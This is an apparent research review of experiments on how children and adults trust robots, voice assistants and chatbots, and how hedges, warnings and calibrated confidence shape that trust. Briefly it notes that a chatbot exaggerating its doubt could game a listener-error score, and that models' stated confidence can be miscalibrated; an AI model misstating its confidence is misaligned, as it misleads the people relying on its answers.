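Adults can gain from less certain answers because their belief depends partly on the confidence they hear. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 adults an AI's judgments about coloured dots, each with a confidence score, and asked whether the AI was right. They estimated that when people start out, the accuracy $v$ they expect from an AI that reports confidence $c$ is on average

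$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = 0.60 + 0.69\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A reported confidence of 70% therefore leaves a typical adult about 77% sure. If the AI is well calibrated, the expected error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an adult who hears nothing and stays at 50%. For this adult, an answer gives a lower expected error than silence once the AI is about 60% sure. People varied widely, but most learned to correct for a consistently over- or underconfident AI when they found out after every answer whether it was right.

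Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* for adults who combine an AI's evidence with their own. They advise designers to withhold the AI's answer when it is too weak.

### How the threshold changes

The 70% threshold depends on several assumptions:

- The child starts at 50% and goes to 90%, whatever the hedge.
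- The chatbot is well calibrated.
- Believing a falsehood and doubting a truth are equally bad.
- If the chatbot says nothing, the child has nobody else to ask.
- Only this question matters, not what the child learns about the chatbot for next time.

If the child notices hedges a little, so that "I think so" leaves them 80% sure instead of 90%, the chatbot can usefully give a hedged answer when it is at least 65% confident. If the child starts out 70% sure that the answer is yes, the chatbot's threshold for giving an answer that takes them to 90% rises to 80% confidence.

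Costs matter much more. If errors count $c$ times as much when the claim is false, answering beats silence when

$$p > \frac{7c}{7c+3}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 70%. For a medical question, a false "it's safe" might be ten times as bad as needless doubt, which would raise the threshold to about 96%.

Having someone else to ask also raises the threshold. Suppose that when the chatbot says "ask a grown-up", the child does so half the time, and the grown-up's answer brings the expected error down to 0.05. The expected error from referring the child is then

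$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.15,$$

and answering does better only if the chatbot is more than 82.5% sure. If the child always asks, the threshold is 95%. A chatbot that both answers and refers the child, as in "I think so, but ask a grown-up first", could do better than either, provided the child follows the second half.

The score doesn't measure honesty, because a chatbot that exaggerates its doubt can score well if the child ends up about as sure as the chatbot really is. A developer who used the listener's error as a training signal would therefore need a separate rule against misstating confidence.

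The biggest unknown is how sure children are after they hear an answer. The 90% in the example is invented, and the block experiments recorded only which of two blocks children chose. The four-year-olds also responded to a hedge more than the child in the example does, though the woman who hedged also acted hesitant and explained at length why she didn't know. Bridgers and colleagues leave open whether children would respond the same way to a robot or a computer.

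## Experiments with robots and voice assistants as informants

Children lose trust in a robot that misnames familiar objects much as they do in a person who makes the same mistake, and the youngest children may be less forgiving of the robot. Children's habit of tracking accuracy therefore carries over fairly well from people to machines. Experimental results differ much more on whether children favour a machine or a person when neither has made a mistake.

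### When the machine has been wrong

In *Robots vs. humans*, Li and Yow (2023) tested three- to five-year-olds from preschools in Singapore. Each child met one informant, either a woman or Nao, a small humanoid robot with a slightly mechanical voice. The informant first named familiar things, such as a ball or a book, correctly for some children and wrongly for others, and then named new things. The woman copied the robot's movements to keep the comparison fair. An experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions so the child wouldn't feel pressured to agree with the informant.

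Children accepted new names from an accurate informant, whether it was the woman or the robot. Li and Yow split the children at the median age, about four years and seven months. The older half rejected what either informant told them if it had been inaccurate. The younger half were more willing to accept new names from the inaccurate woman than from the inaccurate robot.

*Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) found much the same with voice assistants. It assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, just over four years old on average, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or person. The children trusted the voice assistants and robots according to their past accuracy, but they generally trusted people even after mistakes. Three-year-olds may therefore keep believing adults who mislead them partly because those adults are people. A child that age could stop trusting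 a chatbot that calls the family dog a cat, but keep trusting a grandmother who makes the same mistake.

Children can also judge a machine by its past accuracy when they have a person to compare it with. In the second of two experiments reported in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (2023), Li, Liu and colleagues showed 90 children aged three to five and 30 adults videos of a smart speaker called Xiaoai and a woman called Yuanyuan. One named three familiar things correctly and the other got all three wrong, for example by calling trousers shoes. Every age group tended to favour the accurate informant, whether it was the speaker or the woman. Three-year-olds did so less strongly than older children when the experimenter asked whom they trusted.

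The experimenter had also told the children in advance which informant would be right. The result therefore shows that children act on an informant's record when somebody points it out, but not that they would have noticed it themselves. The finding is still relevant to chatbots, because a parent or teacher can point out their mistakes.

*Preschoolers and competent robot* (Huang, 2023) summarises an experiment in which children chose between a competent robot and an incompetent person. Five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot, and three-year-olds had no preference. Whether the robot looked like a person or a truck made no difference. The three-year-olds may have been torn between the robot's accuracy and their leniency towards people.

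### When neither has made a mistake

Several experiments found that children favour the machine. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and a person naming objects. Children who saw one reliable and one unreliable informant preferred the reliable one, while those who saw two reliable informants leaned towards the robot. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that the children also tended to choose the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to. The robot's novelty may explain some of this preference.

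In their first experiment, Li and colleagues gave 90 children aged four to six and 30 adults no information about the informants' past accuracy. The experimenter said that Xiaoai, a smart speaker, and Yuanyuan both knew the answers. Participants preferred the smart speaker overall, and adults did so more than children did.

Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 children aged four to six science questions, such as how fish breathe underwater. Each child chose between a person and whichever of Alexa, Siri and Google Home the child knew best. The person was "a child like you" for 143 children and a teacher for the other 167. In both groups, more children preferred to ask the assistant, and more preferred its explanations.

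In other experiments, children showed no preference for the machine, or preferred people. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, put 30 five- and six-year-olds in a room with an Amazon Echo and a person called Sami. The children saw pictures of unusual animals and chose whom to ask where each one lived. The Echo placed the tarsier, a small furry animal with huge eyes, in the Philippines and Asia, while Sami said Alaska and Antarctica. The children preferred to ask the Echo but showed no clear preference when deciding which answer was right.

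That second result doesn't show that the children trusted Sami and the Echo equally. Wojcik and colleagues' estimate implies that a typical child believed the Echo about 60% of the time, with a plausible range from about 47% to 73%. A study of only 30 children could easily have missed a modest preference. The researchers also suggest that some children may have sided with Sami out of politeness, since Sami was in the room and the Echo had no feelings to hurt.

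*Who do I believe?* (Wang, Tong and Danovitch, 2019), a study of Chinese children aged five to eight, provides the clearest result in favour of people. In an example from MIT Technology Review, the internet says that Mars takes 600 days to orbit the sun and the child's teacher says 700, when the correct answer is 687. Children overwhelmingly trusted the teacher, even when the teacher was wrong, and they also preferred other children to the internet. The magazine discusses this result in an article about voice assistants, but "the internet" has no name or voice, and Danovitch suggests that children struggle to understand what it is.

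In *Shall I Trust You?* (2020), Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues found no substantial difference between children's trust in a person and in a robot. They had 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven and nine play a live game with one or the other. The partner guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, and the child then chose whether to follow the guess. Nobody could see the doll being hidden, so the child had no reason at the start to think the partner knew where it was.

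### Why the results disagree

Age doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, because children's preferences changed with age in different directions:

| Experiment | Machine and person | Change with age |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first experiment | Voice assistant and an unfamiliar woman | Towards the assistant by six, and further in adults |
| Di Dio and colleagues | Robot and an adult, each with different children | Slight lean to the adult at three and to the robot at seven |
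| Stower and colleagues | Robot and an adult on video | Towards the adult between three and six |
| Haber and colleagues | Voice assistant and another child | No clear change between four and six |
| Haber and colleagues | Voice assistant and a teacher | Towards the teacher between four and six |

Most of the results in the table would make sense if older children thought more about what each informant is likely to know. They would then trust a voice assistant more than a stranger, but a teacher more than the assistant. Stower and colleagues' result fits this explanation less well, unless the youngest children chose the robot mainly because it was fun.

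How well children know the informants also matters. The children in Wang and colleagues' study knew their teacher personally. In Haber and colleagues' experiment, the assistant was the one the child knew best, while the teacher was only a picture of someone "who teaches in your school". Haber and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the assistant. Children may prefer whichever informant they know, which would reconcile the two results. Voice assistants also became more familiar in the seven years between the studies.

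The topic affects whom children ask. Li and colleagues gave half of their participants questions about made-up objects and the other half questions about the customs of an imaginary people, such as what to wear to a festival. Participants were more willing to ask the speaker about objects than about customs. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch in which almost all seven- and eight-year-olds thought people were better informants about personal matters. A child who asks a chatbot about planets may still go to a person about a quarrel with a friend.

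But the topic did not clearly affect whose answer Li and colleagues' participants believed. In the second experiment, where one informant had been wrong about everything, the topic no longer affected even whom they asked, and the general preference for the speaker disappeared when the speaker was the inaccurate one. A visible record of mistakes seems to override these other preferences, so the experiments' results differ mostly in cases where children have no such record, which are the cases most like a child asking a chatbot about dinosaurs.

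Another reason for the disagreement is that researchers measure trust in different ways. Haber and colleagues asked, "Do you like what Alexa or the child said?", and a child can like an answer without being sure it is true. Wojcik and colleagues' results suggest that choosing whom to ask is different from both liking an answer and being sure of it.

Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, found a similar gap in older children. They asked fourth- and fifth-graders how they would learn about earthquakes, and about "Blickets", which almost none of the children had heard of. In 74% of 246 answers, children chose a "platform", usually a digital one such as Google but sometimes a book. In the rest, they chose a person. Yet children who chose a person rated the trustworthiness of that person's answers at 6.1 out of 7, compared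 with 5.1 for platforms.

Each child rated only the source they had chosen, so the ratings don't show that the same child trusted people more. The children also had to imagine preparing a presentation within three hours, which may have made a quick source more attractive. Goldstein and colleagues began collecting the answers before ChatGPT was released, so the results provide little direct evidence about chatbots. They do show why a company shouldn't treat heavy use of its chatbot as a sign that children believe it.

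When the researchers asked the children what they would do if they got stuck, 73% of the answers from those who had started with a platform involved a different kind of source or approach, such as asking a person. If a child asks a chatbot the same question for the third time, the chatbot could suggest asking a teacher or parent.

### Poor explanations from a machine

Children who can't check an answer might still notice that its explanation is empty. Haber and colleagues tested this with two informants, one that gave real explanations and one that gave circular ones, which only repeat the question in different words. For example, one informant explained that fish take in water through their gills and absorb oxygen from it into their blood, while the other said that fish breathe under the water and don't live on land.

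When children chose between the assistant and another child, the number who preferred the assistant's explanations didn't clearly depend on whether those explanations were circular. Children also tended to rate the assistant as good at explaining, whether or not its explanations were circular. Four- to six-year-olds may therefore be satisfied with a chatbot's answer that is fluent but explains nothing.

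Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations, but their second experiment only partly supports this. When the other informant was a teacher, more children sided with the assistant if its explanations were real. When asked which was better at answering science questions, children favoured the assistant if it had given the real explanations and were evenly split if the teacher had. Poor explanations reduced the assistant's advantage but didn't put the teacher ahead.

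### When a robot apologises

Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, studied how trust changes after a machine starts making mistakes. In their study, 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word game with a partner on video, either the robot Nao or a young woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested a name for an unfamiliar object, as in "I think it is a lorp", and the player chose from three names. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

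After each mistake, the partner said "oops I made a mistake" to one group of players, the same words followed by "I am so sorry" to another, and "ha ha I told you the wrong one" to a third.

In the first round, about 61% of children followed the partner, whether it was the robot or the woman. Guessing would have produced about 33%. The words "I think" evidently didn't put most of them off, although every partner used those words, so there was no comparison. After one mistake, between 57% and 68% of each group still followed. After two mistakes, only 25% to 43% did, except in the group with the taunting woman, where 7% did.

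The six- and seven-year-olds were more sceptical than the adults. Between the rounds before and after the first mistake, the share of suggestions they followed fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 33 for adults. Four- and five-year-olds didn't differ clearly from either group. Adults lost trust at about the same rate whether the partner apologised or taunted them, even though they recognised the taunting as malicious.

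It isn't obvious who judged the partner better. After two mistakes, the partner had still been right in four of six rounds. Someone who thought mistakes came at random should have kept following, since guessing among three names would be right only a third of the time. The sceptical children seem to have given more weight to the latest mistakes, which worked because the partner never recovered. The same habit would lead them to undertrust a chatbot that happened to make two mistakes in a row after many correct answers.

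Apologies had different effects for the robot and the woman. Older children trusted the robot less than younger children did when it only admitted its mistakes, but Flanagan and colleagues report no such age difference when it apologised. Older children trusted the woman less than younger children did when she apologised. Among the six- and seven-year-olds, the odds of following the apologetic robot were 3.3 times the odds of following the apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children take a person's apology as good manners but a robot's as sincere, because they don't expect a machine to apologise. Ronfard and Lane likewise found that a woman's apology didn't affect whether children believed her next time.

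The effect of the robot's apology is uncertain. Each combination of partner and response had only 28 children, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The plausible range for the 3.3 figure is 1.1 to 10.2. The analysis also compared an apologetic robot with an apologetic woman, so it doesn't show that apologising worked better for the robot than just admitting the mistake.

If the effect is real, it is a reason for caution. From the fifth round on, every name except the partner's counted as correct, so children who kept following the robot because it had apologised got more answers wrong. The apology, "I am so sorry", did not indicate whether the next answer would be right. It also suggests remorse, and a company has no good evidence that its chatbot feels any. Naming the cause of the mistake, such as a blurred photo, would probably help the child more.

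### What children are told about the machine

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, tested whether describing a robot's mental abilities changes how children judge it. In three studies with 287 children aged six to nine, they showed pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour. The "mind" robot could understand, remember, make choices and talk. The "heart" robot could feel happiness, sadness or love, and knew what was nice and what was mean. The "body" robot could feel hungry, tired, sick or in pain. A fourth robot could do nothing the child could do.

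In one of the studies, the experimenter also said what each robot couldn't do and checked that the 96 children had understood. The children then rated each robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"):

| Description | Want to learn from it | Smart | Nice | Want to be friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 2.02 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| Heart | 1.62 | 1.51 | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| Body | 1.51 | 1.34 | 2.02 | 1.75 |
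| None of these | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.27 |

Any human-like ability raised every rating, even one unrelated to knowledge. For example, children wanted to learn more from a robot that could get hungry than from one with no human-like abilities.

Another study tested whether the descriptions affected what children believed. Two robots gave different names for a new object, and 48 children chose between the names. From about seven and a half, children favoured the name given by the "mind" robot over that given by the "heart" robot, with an estimated probability of at least 63%. Younger children showed no clear preference. Another 48 children chose which robot's sharing to copy and favoured neither of these two robots at any age.

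The experimenter in this study didn't say what the robots couldn't do, so some children may have assumed that the "heart" robot could also think. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi also left out the robot with no abilities. Their results therefore show that such a description makes children less keen to learn from a robot, but not that it makes them disbelieve what the robot tells them.

Children's existing beliefs about a machine may also affect how much they trust it. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, children who thought the robot knew the answers to a lot of questions trusted it more, but believing that it could think or tell good from bad made no difference. Adults who saw the robot as more human-like trusted it less. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that preschoolers' beliefs about agency helped explain how much they trusted voice assistants.

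These results suggest that a model should be careful with ordinary phrases such as "I understand" and "I remember". An eight-year-old may take them as a reason to believe the model's factual claims, although they don't show how often it is right. "I love talking to you" is more likely to make the model seem nice than accurate, but it is still a claim about feelings that the company can't support.

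Having the AI deny all ability isn't a good solution either. "I'm only a machine and I can't understand anything" resembles the description that made children least interested in learning, and could lead them to ignore correct answers. It also poorly describes a program that can hold a conversation and solve a maths problem. Telling children they are talking to an AI, as some laws require, leaves them to guess what an AI can do.

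A model could describe abilities that a child can observe, along with their limits: "I can help you with fractions, but I can't see your worksheet, so read me the question." This gives the child some idea of when to rely on the model, as does a warning that a tutor can make mistakes, but it is more specific. It may still do little for children under about seven, who didn't use descriptions of the robots to decide whom to believe. In these studies a person described the robot, but a child who hears a chatbot describe itself must also decide whether to believe the description.

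## Experiments on hedges and warnings from AI systems

A developer can signal doubt about an AI's answers with a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes", a hedge on every answer, or hedges only on answers in which the model has lower confidence. Warnings and constant hedges seem mostly to make people more cautious about everything. Hedges that vary with the model's confidence can also help adults tell good answers from bad ones, but adults who know nothing else about the subject gain little from them. Almost all the evidence comes from adults and older pupils. No experiment from 2026 appears to have varied a language model's hedges with children.

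### Uniform and informative doubt

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a user believes them all. After reading a general warning, the user rejects 20 answers. Because the warning doesn't show which answers are wrong, the user rejects 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones on average. If the chatbot instead hedges the 20 answers it is least sure of, and 12 of those are wrong, a user who rejects the hedged answers rejects 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

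By Bayes' rule, a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

If the chatbot hedges every answer, the probability of a hedge is 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the user learns nothing about any particular answer from the hedge. With the 20 selected hedges, a hedge multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $(8/70)/(12/30) \approx 0.29$, so a hedged answer has a 40% chance of being right instead of 70%.

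A general warning can still help if it makes people check. If the warned user looks up 20 answers in a reliable source instead of rejecting them, they avoid the 6 false answers and keep all 70 true ones. A child who can't look anything up doesn't get that benefit.

### General warnings

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo (*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*). The pupils practised solving systems of linear equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. One group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The other group read only "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had written all the hints and feedback in advance.

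The warned pupils asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The groups made errors at similar rates (0.49 and 0.46 per step) and did not clearly differ in how long they took.

Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have asked for more hints after learning that Maddox could be wrong because they doubted a hint and wanted another to clarify it, or because the warning made them more aware of their own uncertainty. They add that asking for more hints isn't always a sign of careful thinking, since pupils can also overuse them. A second hint also comes from Maddox, so it isn't an independent check on the first.

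The experiment can't show whether warned pupils would have caught errors, since there were none to catch. It also doesn't show whether the warning affected learning, because class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 adults two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered each question, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad, and then answered again. Correct answers earned a bonus.

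Some participants saw the advice with a fixed disclaimer, and others saw it with the model's lower-confidence words highlighted. Others got no answer, only guidance for working it out themselves. A control group saw the plain advice.

Bo and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when people followed the AI's advice if it was right and their own judgment if it was wrong. The changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Perhaps this is because people who doubt a logical argument can go through it again, but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. If so, a warning will help least with questions that users can't work through themselves.

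Of the three interventions, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance, although only highlighting pointed to particular parts of an answer. Bo and colleagues note that readers may misunderstand the highlighting because it shows the model's confidence in each word, not whether the claim is true. A hedge in plain language avoids this problem, at least for people who understand the hedge.

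### Hedging every answer

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied people learning science and technology online with a chatbot that made factual errors. Most struggled to notice the errors, even though they could use reading materials and the internet. The errors they missed harmed their learning and their belief in their own ability.

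In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), the same team then tested two changes. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that hedges need to be more credible and that designers have to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

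Neither study's abstract gives the learners' ages, so the results are not evidence about young children. A ten-year-old who stops believing a homework chatbot may have fewer other sources of help than an adult taking an online course.

### Hedging answers at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", based on real answers from the search tool Copilot in Bing. Four of the AI's eight answers were wrong. Everyone could search the internet.

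One of the groups with the AI saw only plain answers. In another, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The experiment therefore shows how people react to hedges, but not how much they would gain from hedges that reflected the model's confidence.

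Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw only answers without hedges. They also answered more questions correctly, 72.8% compared with 63.9%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance. Participants without an AI answered the most questions correctly, at 74.2%.

Random hedges could help because the AI was wrong half of the time and people trusted it far more than that. The researchers estimated how often people answered correctly in each situation:

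| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, plain answer | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answer | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge cost people 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and gained them 8.4 when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to an AI that was right with probability $q$, a random hedge would help only when

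$$8.4\,(1-q) > 3.0\,q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q < 0.74.$$

For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 0.57. These figures are rough because the breakdown was exploratory and people might treat a more accurate AI differently. Still, they suggest that adding hedges indiscriminately to the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time would do more harm than good, unless accepting a wrong answer were much worse than missing a right one.

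The first-person hedges also seem to have worked partly as a general warning. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly more often than people who never saw a hedge (43.6% vs. 33.0%).

Part of the benefit probably came from people checking the answers. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. The hedges thus reversed a little of the drop in searching that came with using the AI, from 93% of the questions among people without an AI to 19% among those who saw only plain AI answers.

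People also disagreed about why the AI hedged. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought it couldn't answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding blame, trying to seem human, or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who believes a chatbot hedges for legal reasons has little reason to check a hedged answer more carefully than its other answers.

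First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Microsoft draws on this experiment in its design guidance and gives first-person hedges as an example for developers. But it warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and says developers should test them with a system's actual users, who for a talking toy are children.

### Hedges that follow the model's confidence

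A model can hedge informatively only if it can estimate, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared what three language models' internal probabilities revealed about their answers with what people could tell from the text. The participants were 301 American adults aged 18 to 79, with a median age of 34.

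In the first experiment, participants read a question and a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia. Participants didn't see the model's internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. If $C$ is the confidence someone places in an answer, the measure is

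$$P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}})$$

for a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect discrimination gives 100%. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while the people scored between 59% and 60%. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the reader.

The second experiment varied whether explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". At this stage the phrases did not depend on the model's real confidence, so any question could appear with any of them. Participants' confidence rose and fell with the phrases, whichever model had produced the text.

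The researchers then worked out what would have happened if they had. They chose two cut-off points, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability $p$:

- "not sure" when $p \le \theta_1$
- "somewhat sure" when $\theta_1 < p \le \theta_2$
- "sure" when $p > \theta_2$

In the ratings that remained, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence that informative hedges can help adults. But nobody in the experiment spent time with an AI that hedged this way. People who did might learn to rely on its hedges more or stop noticing them.

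But matching the phrases to the models' confidence didn't improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants knew that some of the model's answers were doubtful but had no better ones to give. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers about it.

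A hedge is useful whenever doing nothing or asking someone is a good option. For example, someone who reads "I'm not sure this mushroom is safe" can leave the mushroom alone without knowing what it is. A hedge helps much less when someone has to pick an answer and knows nothing else about the question, as is true of many children doing homework.

Developers also can't count on models to hedge unprompted at the right moments. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), for example, cites work in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

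### Length and fluency

People treat a long answer as a sign of accuracy. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, the explanations also came in three lengths. For one of the models, a typical explanation had 115 words in the long version, 34 in the short version, and 9 in the shortest, which stated only the answer and the model's confidence. People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were right. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference too small to matter.

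Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model's explanation may sound more certain than its internal probability warrants, because once the model has produced an answer, it continues with text that fits that answer. A reader who treats the explanation as separate evidence counts the same guess twice.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a made-up model called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that some of them noticed the contradiction.

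Shorter answers may make logical errors easier to spot. In Li and colleagues' 2026 study, learners with a less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors involving a logical fallacy. They didn't consult other resources any more often, so they probably caught these errors by reading the chatbot's answers. A shorter answer can't help readers catch a wrong date in this way if its logic is sound.

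This is a reason for children's chatbots to keep answers short, which children need anyway given their reading ability. It is less clear that children would notice contradictions. In Haber and colleagues' experiment, four- to six-year-olds did not clearly prefer a voice assistant's real explanations to its circular ones when the alternative was another child. A source helps only someone who can open and read it, so a chatbot might instead give a young child a picture of the beetle to compare with the one in the garden.

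### How much doubt a phrase conveys

Adults react differently to phrases that look alike. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on "I am certain it's" 96% of the time.

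The language an AI answers in also matters. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair. Participants saw trivia questions with the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did this in both languages, so the study compared the same people across languages.

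Participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that this is because Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so listeners don't take a hedge as a strong sign of doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, but the extra hedging did not make its users safer.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk from confident wrong answers by multiplying two figures. One is how often people relied on strongly worded answers, and the other is how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong:

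| Language | People relied on a strongly worded answer | Strongly worded answer was wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

By this estimate, the risk in Japanese was almost 1.6 times the risk in English. The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. This had to be true of participants who saw only an answer's opening words, but people who read a full answer may notice that something is wrong.

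The Japanese result also suggests a risk in hedging every answer, in any language. If a chatbot starts every reply with "I think", its users may learn to treat the phrase as a habit of speech. They would then overlook it when the chatbot is actually unsure. This is only a guess, because Rathi and colleagues tested differences between languages, not changes over time. A developer could test it by following new users for a few weeks.

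These results provide little evidence about people who struggle with a second language, because all the participants rated their own ability as advanced. A developer who translates a hedge word for word would still be wise to test it in the new language before relying on it.

Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on ones that say "I'm certain". A chatbot that states a guess as a fact may therefore convey more confidence than one that says it is certain.

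### People who distrust an AI and use it anyway

Hedges could change what people believe about an AI without changing how much they use it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students aged 18 to 32. The students compared human-written and AI-generated explanations of electrical engineering and talked about where they went for help.

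The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI, but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They said AI makes things up and is bad at maths, but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student said AI was the only option at two in the morning.

A study of eight students can't show how common this is, and Pal and colleagues didn't vary the AI's hedges. But if their account is right, a hedge may lower students' trust in an AI without changing how much they use it. The researchers suggest that an AI that says it is uncertain should also direct students to a person, and that it could help them write the question they are afraid to ask. For a younger pupil, a chatbot could say, "I'm not sure about this one. You could ask your teacher, 'Why do we flip the second fraction?'"

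### The nearest evidence on children

Girouard-Hallam and colleagues tested how 124 children aged 5 to 12 judge smart speakers that admit ignorance. Each child saw 12 pairs of speakers and chose the better speaker in each pair. Both speakers in a pair were asked the same question. One gave an exact answer, and the other said it didn't know because nobody could answer the question precisely. The researchers scripted all the answers, so no language model was involved.

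Some questions had no knowable answer, such as what the most popular boys' name will be in three years. One speaker said it would definitely be Blaise. Younger children tended to choose speakers that gave exact answers like this. From about age 8, most children preferred the speaker that admitted it didn't know the future. For impossible counts, such as the number of blades of grass that sprouted in New York State in a year, they consistently preferred the speaker that admitted not knowing only from about age 10.

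When a question did have an answer, less than a quarter of the children's choices went to the speaker that said it didn't know. So the older children were not just rewarding modesty, and a chatbot that said "I don't know" to everything would probably not impress them.

At about the same ages, children start to credit people for admitting that something can't be known. The University of Montana's *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust* (2026) similarly reports that children think more critically about people's confidence by age 8. But the speakers in this experiment refused to answer and gave a reason, and the child had two speakers to compare. The result doesn't show how a child responds to a single chatbot that says, "I think it's a wren."

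Children may value informative hedges in principle. Children who had designed their own chatbots told Ozturk and colleagues that they would trust a chatbot more if its confidence matched its accuracy. However, it is harder to notice this match while using a chatbot than to say it would increase trust.

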